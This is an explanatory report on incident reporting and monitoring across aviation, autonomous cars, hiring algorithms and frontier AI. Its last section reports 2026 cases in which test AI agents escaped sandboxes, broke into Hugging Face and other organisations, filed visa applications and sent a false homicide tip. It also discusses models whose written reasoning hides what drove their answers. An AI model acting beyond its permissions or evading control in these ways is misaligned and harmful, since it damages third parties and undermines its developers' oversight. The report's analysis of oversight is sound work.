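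People still had to decide what counted as an event. In August 2011, an airliner broke down at Charlotte airport and partly blocked the protected area beside a runway. Controllers cleared 157 take-offs and landings past it. Staff at first classified these as runway incursions, but the FAA later reclassified all 157 as non-events because senior officials judged that safety had not been reduced. The officials may have been right about the risk, but their decision changed the national error count by more than 8%.

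The total is therefore a poor measure of safety. Reported operational errors rose from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010, which the FAA attributed mainly to better reporting. But errors also rose by 39% at the high-altitude centres, where automatic detection was already running, so controllers were probably making more errors. Another 147 errors were landings in Southern California that counted as errors only after a regulator withdrew a waiver. According to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*, the count then rose from 1,895 in 2011 to 4,394 in 2012 as automatic and non-punitive reporting spread.

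Voluntary reports remained useful even with automatic detection. About half of the events that controllers described in confidential reports were missing from the FAA's official database. The FAA thought TARP detected the vast majority of losses of separation, but the inspector general knew of no attempt to match the two sources. Matching them would have been a simple way to test completeness, and the overlap could have been used to estimate, by capture–recapture, how many events both had missed.

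### Close encounters near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy presented the investigation's analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). She said airline pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters through one voluntary programme between February 2020 and October 2024, or about 18 a year. An automatic FAA system, by contrast, had recorded helicopters and airplanes there within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 390 times a month.

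Many aircraft within a mile of each other were probably in no danger, because pilots near the airport often kept clear of other aircraft by sight. The apparent reporting rate of about 0.4% of close encounters may therefore understate how often pilots reported dangerous ones. KBIA (2025) gives the NTSB's count for October 2021 to December 2024 as 15,214 close encounters in 944,179 commercial operations. The aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically in only 85 of those encounters, or about 26 a year. Compared with that number, 18 pilot reports would look like a reporting rate of around 70%.

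Neither percentage is a real reporting rate, because the two sources cover different periods and nobody has matched the reports to the recorded encounters. But the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the threshold for a close encounter. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them.

The same automatic system also produced 874 preliminary risk reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. The reviewers failed to recognize dangerous encounters that the system had recorded. They mainly asked whether anyone had broken a rule and did not normally look for matching voluntary reports. A close encounter could be within the rules and still be dangerous if the crew had agreed to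 keep clear by sight.

The information was also scattered. The regional airline reviewed its own pilots' reports and collision advisories but had no access to the FAA's proximity data. The Army did not routinely use FAA data. It also had no flight-data monitoring for helicopters operating near major airports, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. Helicopter crews often did not know that they had triggered a collision advisory in an airliner. One operator changed its procedures when it learned that its helicopters had done so.

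People had recognised the danger before the accident. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, and later repeated the request, but the FAA did not act on it. The FAA also refused to mark the danger areas on the helicopter chart, because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground. According to FlightGlobal, Homendy told reporters in March 2025 that the FAA could have used the encounter data at any time. The NTSB included the failure to review available data in the probable cause of the accident, along with the position of the route and the failure to act on recommendations. More complete data would probably have changed little unless someone with the authority to move the route had used it.

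The Washington case also suggests a drawback of automating a record. Until 2023, supervisors in the tower had to log when and why they combined the helicopter controller's position with that of the controller handling airliners. The NTSB concluded that dropping this requirement had made supervisors less likely to consider the risks of combining the positions, as happened on the night of the accident. Software could easily have logged the time, but the supervisor would not have had to think of a reason.

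### Recordings that no one kept

The cockpit voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines flight that lost its door plug stored only two hours of sound. Nobody saved the recording in time, so the recorder overwrote the audio of the accident. The NTSB wants airlines to fit 25-hour recorders and to adopt effective procedures for saving the recording after an accident. The procedures matter because a 25-hour recorder gives people more time but still overwrites the audio if nobody saves it.

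Radar data had a similar problem. In 2009, the FAA's high-altitude centres kept the data for 15 days and approach facilities for 45 days, but inspectors had 90 days to investigate a pilot deviation. By the time an inspector suspected that the controller was at fault, the facility could have destroyed the data without breaking any rule. For this reason, the inspector general's auditors could not determine the controller's role in four cases.

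A retention period has to cover the time it takes to discover an event and then investigate it. If a whistleblower comes forward after 60 days and the investigation takes another 90, the organisation must keep the data for at least 150 days. Keeping everything that long can be expensive, so an organisation can instead save the relevant recordings as soon as an alert appears. But this does not help with events that nobody suspected at the time.

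### Emission monitors and satellites

The Dallas managers selected favourable data but are not known to have changed any. A firm that runs its own sensors may be able to falsify the measurements. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared measurements from firms' own sensors with satellite data. Chinese power plants had to monitor the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys continuously, and stricter limits took effect for them in July 2014. The plants' monitors recorded an average fall of about 14% in sulphur dioxide concentrations.

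Satellite readings broadly matched the plants' figures where the new limits were less strict, but did not confirm the reported fall in the regions with the strictest limits. Plants there had the most to gain from false readings, so falsification or selective omission is a plausible explanation. The comparison cannot prove that an individual plant misreported, because a satellite measures the pollution above an area, which may include other sources, while a chimney monitor measures its concentration in the exhaust gas. It does help inspectors decide where to take their own measurements.

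Unlike in the Gujarat experiment, the data from the Chinese plants' monitors did not pass through an auditor. Plants still have an interest in what the readings are, even when measurement is automatic and nobody has to write them down.

### What an AI agent's log contains

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. If a company asked one to pay its suppliers, a detailed log would contain the time of each step, the model's name and version, the company's instructions, and the invoices the agent read. It would also list every tool the agent used, the details it entered, the result it received, and any approval by a person. One entry might record that the agent sent €4,800 to a particular account at 10:14 and that the bank accepted the payment.

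This log becomes an anomaly log, an automatic record that marks departures from what was expected, only if someone has defined what to expect. For example, a rule could flag payments to accounts that are not on the supplier list. Without such a rule, the log would contain the mistaken payment, but nothing would distinguish it from hundreds of correct ones.

Logs also differ in how much they store. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for monitoring software, has drafted one for AI systems. By default, the draft leaves out the text of instructions and answers, which may be sensitive or very long. An investigator with such a log might learn that the agent made a payment but not what the company had asked it to do. Storing the full text would help the investigator but would create a large collection of customers' private information.

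To test whether the supplier agent's log is complete, an auditor could start from the company's bank statement. If one agent passes part of the task to another, she also needs the second agent's log and a reference number shared by both logs. Otherwise, nobody may be able to reconstruct what happened, even if each log is complete.

Even a full log may not show why a model did something. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions with added hints to models that write out their reasoning before answering. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, and a multiple-choice question is much simpler than a long task. Still, investigators have good reason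 to treat written reasoning as evidence about a decision, not as a complete account of it.

Reading the logs is also hard work. For *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal, Mehta and colleagues had people mark 841 errors in 148 agent logs, then asked language models to find them. The best model scored only about 11% on a measure that required it to identify both the location and the type of each error. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is probably out of date. The result still illustrates that an error can be in the log but hard to find, much like the 62 misclassified events in the Dallas radar data.

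### The EU's logging duties

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) makes logging compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. These systems must record at least when each use started and ended, which database was searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

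Article 19 requires providers, the firms that develop these systems or have them developed, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and requires them to monitor how the systems operate. A bank that uses another firm's credit-scoring system may therefore have to keep logs that the provider never sees.

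The six-month minimum is longer than the FAA's 45 days, but it may still be too short. If a rejected job applicant suspects discrimination only after eight months, the employer may already have lawfully deleted the log. A longer minimum would help in such cases, but it would also require employers to keep applicants' personal data for longer. The Act partly leaves this balance to data-protection law and firms' own judgement.

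These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. Being very capable does not by itself make an AI agent high-risk. A simple program that ranks job applicants falls under the logging duties, while a much more capable agent that writes software for a retailer may not.

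Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into detailed requirements. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were drafting a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and a European committee was drafting one covering logging, transparency and human oversight. Such standards can specify a format and a minimum set of entries, but they can hardly set one anomaly threshold for every organization, since a payment to a new account may be routine for a retailer and alarming for a pension fund.

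### Nine real alerts in a thousand

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if true anomalies are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, 10 of which contain a true anomaly. A detector that catches 90% of true anomalies and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal runs would raise 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real, and the detector would miss one anomaly.

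If staff need 15 minutes for each alert, reading all of them takes about 252 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for one person. If they read only 100 chosen at random, they have a 61% chance of seeing at least one real alert, but will probably miss most of the nine real ones. For half of all alerts to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one normal run in 111,000, instead of one in 1,000.

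Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of the collision alerts air traffic controllers receive are nuisance alerts, and suggesting that so many may lead to poor responses to the critical ones. In the half hour before the Washington accident, the alert was audible during 18 of the controllers' radio transmissions. When it sounded for the two aircraft that collided, the controller responded within about six seconds, so he does not seem to have ignored it. But it looked and sounded the same as less serious alerts, and the NTSB has recommended that alerts indicate how severe the conflict is.

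A company can do something similar by ranking its alerts, so that an unexplained payment of €1 million comes before a failed file download. It can also pass all 1,009 alerts through a second check. If this check keeps 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones, about 8 real and 10 false alerts remain, which one person could read in an afternoon. But the company would then miss about two of the 10 anomalies instead of one. The second check will work less well if it tends to make the same mistakes as the detector.

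In practice, the company does not know that there were 10 anomalies. It can estimate how many its system misses by planting test cases and counting how many reach the person responsible for external reports. A test that counted only alerts would have scored all 874 preliminary reports from the FAA's system near Washington as successes.

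## AI systems already under reporting or disclosure duties

Companies whose AI systems drive cars on American roads have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021. This is probably the longest record of mandatory incident reporting for AI. One company has admitted filing a false report, and another is under investigation for filing late.

### Which crashes count

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, created the duty through a standing general order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies to the companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of driving software.

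The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed, but a human has to watch the road throughout. A crash counts only if the system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A company therefore cannot omit a crash on the grounds that the software handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact.

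| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, or an airbag deployed | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Only lesser property damage | Report by the 15th of the next month, with exceptions | No report |

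The exceptions concern crashes that cause $1,000 or less in damage. The company has to report these only if no other vehicle was involved or its own vehicle struck something. If another driver lightly scratches a robotaxi that is waiting at a red light, the company does not have to report it.

The 2025 amendment relaxed the duty in several ways. Earlier versions gave companies only one day to report some crashes. They also required a report when a car with driver assistance was towed away, even if nobody was hurt and no airbag deployed. The amendment removed this requirement, so NHTSA may never learn of such crashes. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, criticised the removal and said NHTSA should have strengthened the programme instead. A narrower duty is easier to comply with, so companies could file a larger share of the required reports while the regulator learns less.

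The order has not changed again in 2026, as far as the public record shows. In March, NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for another three years. The agency had also announced a plan to make the order a permanent rule, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. The amended text keeps the duty in force until April 2028, although Mondaq gave the order's expiry date as April 2026.

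The reporting period starts when the company receives "notice", which the order defines broadly enough to include an unverified news story, customer complaint or lawsuit. Unlike a European airline, an American carmaker therefore cannot postpone the deadline by investigating first, but it does not have to report a crash it has not heard about.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. It ran over her and stopped, but did not detect her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to prosecutors (Local News Matters, 2024).

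Cruise staff had seen video of the dragging by the next morning, and the company recognised that it had to report the event. Its report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. The company's verbal summary also left it out, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Cruise completed the first four steps of the reporting chain but failed at the last, description.

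California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's permits, met the company on 3 October. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned from another government agency that the car had moved again. It asked for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video to several agencies but had trouble with the internet connection. Staff had also decided to rely on the video to show the dragging instead of mentioning it.

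The lawyers' report, published in January 2024, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Liedtke (2024) reported for the Associated Press that it also disclosed a Justice Department investigation. In November, Cruise accepted a harsher account when it agreed to resolve a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Neither account is a wholly independent finding about what individual employees intended, because Cruise was paying the lawyers and the settlement spared it a trial.

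Cruise's criminal fine was $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the case on condition that the company cooperate and file annual reports, and they credited its prompt internal investigation, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September for the incomplete reports, and California's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, had fined Cruise $112,500.

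These penalties total about $2.1 million, very little for a business in which General Motors had invested billions. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operations across the country within days of the suspension, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later. The DMV cited both the danger to the public and the misrepresentation as grounds for the suspension, and it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been candid. It is therefore unclear how much of the loss was a penalty for the omission.

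A company can ask NHTSA to keep confidential its written narrative of a crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. Cruise's omission of the dragging supports this argument, because the dragging belonged in the narrative and witnesses can point out an omission only if they can read the narrative.

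### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla was meeting its duty to report crashes. NHTSA (2025) had found numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes. Companies had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla had filed many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It told the agency that a problem with its data collection had caused the delay and that it had fixed the problem.

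The following month, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed more than 120 reports that the agency considered potentially late. Some of the report numbers are consecutive, such as 10012 to 10017, which fits the agency's description of a batch.

The reporting deadline runs from the date a company receives notice of a crash, so a long gap between crash and report does not in itself prove a breach. NHTSA therefore began by asking Tesla for the date it first received notice of each crash. That date may depend on which system failed. If a faulty module in the car never transmitted any data, Tesla may have had no notice until it learned of the crash another way. If the data reached Tesla's servers but a database query failed to pick out the crash, Tesla arguably had notice when the data arrived, because the order counts information received in any form, including electronic. NHTSA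 asked about both kinds of failure, and about older data that Tesla had begun to search again after realising that its systems had missed crashes.

The September letter also came close to testing whether Tesla's crash reports were complete. NHTSA had received allegations that Tesla had not reported crashes that customers had told it about, involving Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more advanced driver-assistance system. The agency asked Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that it had learned of through customers' claims but had not reported. In October, NHTSA sent a new letter under the same title without this request. The agency instead asked how Tesla handled complaints and lawsuits that the company's own data did not support, and which data sources might still be incomplete. The letter contained no explanation for the change. Tesla can answer the new questions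 by describing its procedures, whereas the original request would have produced a list that the agency could check case by case.

In the October letter, NHTSA asked why Tesla had not reported one specific crash, which had killed four people and which Tesla had attributed to a drunk driver. Tesla may have a good reason, since the duty applies only if its system was engaged. But under the definition of notice, a plausible claim that the system was engaged can be enough to require a report, even if the company believes its own data shows otherwise.

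Some reports may be missing altogether. A separate NHTSA investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), examined crashes in which glare, dust or similar conditions impaired the cameras. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believed this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period it examined.

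The same document describes a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 that Tesla reported seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began to develop an update to the software that detects impaired camera vision. The dates do not prove that the report prompted the update, and Tesla may have received notice of the crash long after it happened. If it did prompt the update, an earlier report might have brought the work forward by months.

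The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, so a single report that was 90 days late could cost about $2.5 million. The total for a related series of violations cannot exceed about $139 million. If NHTSA treated all the listed reports as violations in one series, the penalties would reach that limit once each report was about six weeks late. But the $1.5 million penalty on Cruise suggests that the agency may settle for far less.

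NHTSA set a deadline of 21 November 2025 for Tesla's answer. In January 2026, Tesla asked for more time in another investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It complained that having to answer several inquiries at once, including the one on late crash reports, affected the quality of its responses, according to Electrek (2026). It still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day. The inquiry into late reports was still open in late April 2026, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026), and no outcome appears to have been made public since.

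### What a carmaker can know

Ford learned of a fatal San Antonio crash involving BlueCruise, its driver-assistance system, from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of another in Philadelphia when NTSB investigators contacted the company a month after that crash. Consumer Reports cites the NTSB's finding that Ford used telematics, the data that cars send to their manufacturer, to evaluate BlueCruise but had not designed its telematics programmes to transmit crash data. Ford may have complied fully with the order in both cases, because it could not report crashes it did not know about.

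Counts of reports are therefore as misleading for carmakers as they were for Edmondson's hospital units. A carmaker that receives crash data from its cars will report more crashes, and so appear more dangerous, than one that relies on complaints and news stories, even if both comply fully. A carmaker can reduce both its workload and its apparent crash rate by collecting less data, like the firm Pfaff and Sanchirico describe, which is better off not investigating.

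Consumer Reports proposes requiring manufacturers to identify and report crashes if they have the technical ability to receive data from their vehicles or monitor the vehicles' performance. These manufacturers would then have to look for crashes as well as report the ones they learn about. The requirement would probably have covered Ford, which already received some data from its cars. But it would also give manufacturers some reason not to build that ability. NHTSA could avoid this by requiring every car with such a system to send a short message when an airbag deploys. New car models in the European Union have had to call the emergency services automatically after a serious crash since 2018, so the technology exists. One message after a crash would also raise much smaller privacy concerns than constant transmission of driving data.

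### Has anyone checked the other companies?

No published audit seems to compare crashes with reports across all the companies on NHTSA's list. The known reporting failures came to light one at a time. Another agency told the DMV about the Cruise car's movement, and the NTSB was already investigating the Ford crashes. Tesla's delays were visible because its reports gave the dates of the crashes, but the reports would not have shown any crashes it omitted. The lack of a similar inquiry into another manufacturer is therefore weak evidence that its reports are complete.

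A completeness test would be easier here than in most industries. NHTSA notes in its order that crash information is widely available from police and from its own databases, which include a national register of fatal crashes. The agency could take a random sample of fatal crashes involving cars with driver assistance and ask each manufacturer whether the system was engaged. Police records often don't show this, so the agency would have to inspect data in the car or on the manufacturer's servers. For robotaxis, it could also use the collision reports that companies testing in California must send to the state. These would be a weaker check, because the same company writes both reports and may omit the same crash from both.

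### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to disclose information about certain hiring algorithms, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex and race or ethnicity within the year before its use, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates in advance.

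In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures. They found audit results from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not mean that more than 95% of the employers broke the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have used one that the law does not cover, since the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this generally means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A recruiter who looks at the score but says interviews matter more can therefore conclude that no audit is required. Employers may also notify candidates by post or email, and a student browsing the website would not see those notices.

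The compliance rate depends almost entirely on how many of the 391 employers had a covered tool. If 10% did, 18 published audits would mean that about 46% of them met the duty to publish. If half did, the rate would be about 9%. Wright and colleagues could not determine the share from outside, and called the result "null compliance" because a missing disclosure could mean either that the employer was breaking the law or that the law did not apply to it.

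The city's enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined the work of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They called these cases potential for the same reason that Wright and colleagues could not calculate a compliance rate, but the difference still suggests that the department's review was not thorough.

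The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about such tools. When the auditors made test calls to the city's information line, operators misrouted 75% of them. Better call handling would probably help only a little, because rejected applicants rarely know that an algorithm was involved. An employer that fails to notify candidates also withholds the information they would need to complain.

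### AI incidents in securities filings

Public companies in the United States must disclose certain events and risks to investors, which might include serious AI failures. A 2026 study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* traced 307 recorded AI incidents at 21 companies and could identify only seven (2.3%) in the companies' securities filings.

This measures disclosure, not compliance, because securities law contains no general duty to report AI incidents. Companies mostly have to disclose what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A chatbot that gives thousands of users harmful advice may hardly affect the value of a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, even if the harm matters a great deal to those users. Lawyers can also describe AI risks in general terms without mentioning that any of them has already led to an incident. Companies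 could therefore comply fully with securities law and still leave most of the 307 incidents out of their filings.

The study is more useful as a warning against using investor disclosure as a substitute for incident reporting. A regulator who read only these filings would have missed nearly all the recorded incidents, including any that other developers could have learned from. The list of incidents was probably incomplete too, because an AI failure usually enters a public record only after someone outside the company notices it.

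### Discretion and outside evidence

All of these rules leave some judgement to the company, but outsiders can check some judgements much more easily than others. NHTSA's order relies heavily on events such as an airbag deployment or a trip to hospital, which leave records with the police, hospitals and insurers. A carmaker can hardly deny that the crash happened, though it may dispute whether its software was engaged. Local Law 144 depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, and securities law on how important an incident is to investors. Under either law, a company can decide it has nothing to disclose without leaving any trace that would contradict it.

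Outside evidence was important in most of the known failures, partly because failures without it are less likely to be discovered. If the Cruise car had stopped and then moved 20 feet with nobody underneath, people outside the company would have had little reason to ask for the rest of the video. There may be many such omissions, but these cases don't show how many.

Outside evidence also works best together with a company's own records. The DMV learned from the other agency what to ask for, and Cruise's video then showed what the car had done. Without the tip, the DMV might never have asked for the full recording, and it would have had to rely on Cruise's description if it hadn't obtained that recording. This dependence on outside evidence could be a serious problem for reports under laws such as California's SB 53, because a failure inside an AI developer's own systems may have no witnesses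 outside the company.

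## Frontier AI developers: reporting laws and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. A new California law required AI developers to report certain incidents, but state officials decided that it did not cover this one. Over the next three months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed further cases in which their models had acted without permission on other organisations' systems. These cases are the best evidence so far of how developers of the most capable models behave when something goes wrong, but they mostly show what developers do when no law requires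 them to report.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. Since 1 January 2026, every frontier developer has had to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

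The law defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result. (The weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves.)
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
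- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

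These definitions leave out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. A model that escaped control and destroyed $900 million worth of property without injuring anyone would probably not be reportable either, unless it had also deceived its developer, which is the only type of near miss the law covers.

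The report only has to contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Unlike the operator of an American nuclear reactor, an AI developer does not have to give the cause or mention earlier similar events, so investigators could learn very little from a report that satisfies the law.

Developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The statute, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, requires Cal OES to review reports from developers and allows it to review those from the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

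Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

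### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to the National Law Review, the period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A New York developer therefore cannot safely wait until it finishes its investigation. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident but does not define that word. New York can fine large developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

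The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

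The EU duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is less clear how far the duty extends to models still in testing, or to a break-in that causes no lasting damage.

### "Not optional"

The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that existing laws cover some AI incidents because of their consequences. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to tell people about certain leaks of their personal data. These data-breach laws place the duty on the company that suffers the breach. If an AI agent steals customer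 records from a retailer, the retailer has to notify its customers, but the agent's developer may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

In October 2026, the White House appeared to go further. After Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed several incidents, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, issued a statement. It said that notifying those affected and repairing the damage was a national security duty and "not optional". The Force also said that it would not tolerate late reports, but named no penalty for them, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that the Force did not specify how anyone would monitor compliance.

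A statement of this kind does not create a legal duty on its own. It came shortly after the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House promising internal controls and outside audits. The Force may still have some influence over developers. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, and his agency can act against companies that mislead consumers about safety. But the Force cannot respond to an incident that a company never discloses.

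### Who noticed, and when

The table lists the main incidents. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's test breaches in July. Most of the other dates are less certain because they come from the Super Intelligence Force's exchange with Anthropic and from AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a commentary blog.

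| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | First to notice | Notice given | Duty under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face already knew; OpenAI then told the public | No, according to Cal OES |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Unclear | Unclear | Australian government, 10 September | Apparently not |
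| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | From April | Unclear | Unclear | Public, 30 July | Apparently not |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | Apparently Anthropic | State Department, by October | Apparently not |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide | July | 28 September | Apparently Anthropic | Philadelphia police, 7 October | Apparently not |

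"Apparently not" means that nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage on the scale that SB 53 requires. It is not an official ruling. The EU duty is harder to assess because it defines a serious incident more broadly, but the visa applications and the false tip are unlikely to qualify.

None of these events seems to have caused great harm. The State Department processed none of the visa applications, and a spam filter caught the homicide tip before any police officer read it. AI Central argues that the press covers AI incidents much as it covers plane crashes, so the public hears about each failure but not about the far more numerous occasions when AI systems work properly. This is a reasonable caution about how dangerous the individual events were, but they are still a useful test of reporting, since safety regulators in other industries want to hear about near misses as well as accidents.

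### Events that developers missed

Philadelphia officials criticised Anthropic for the delay in telling the police about the homicide tip, but most of the delay came before Anthropic knew of it. The tip dates from July and went unnoticed for 59 to 89 days, depending on the exact date. Anthropic then took nine days to call the police. The visa application from May seems to have gone unnoticed for about four months. A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in either case, because the deadline runs from discovery.

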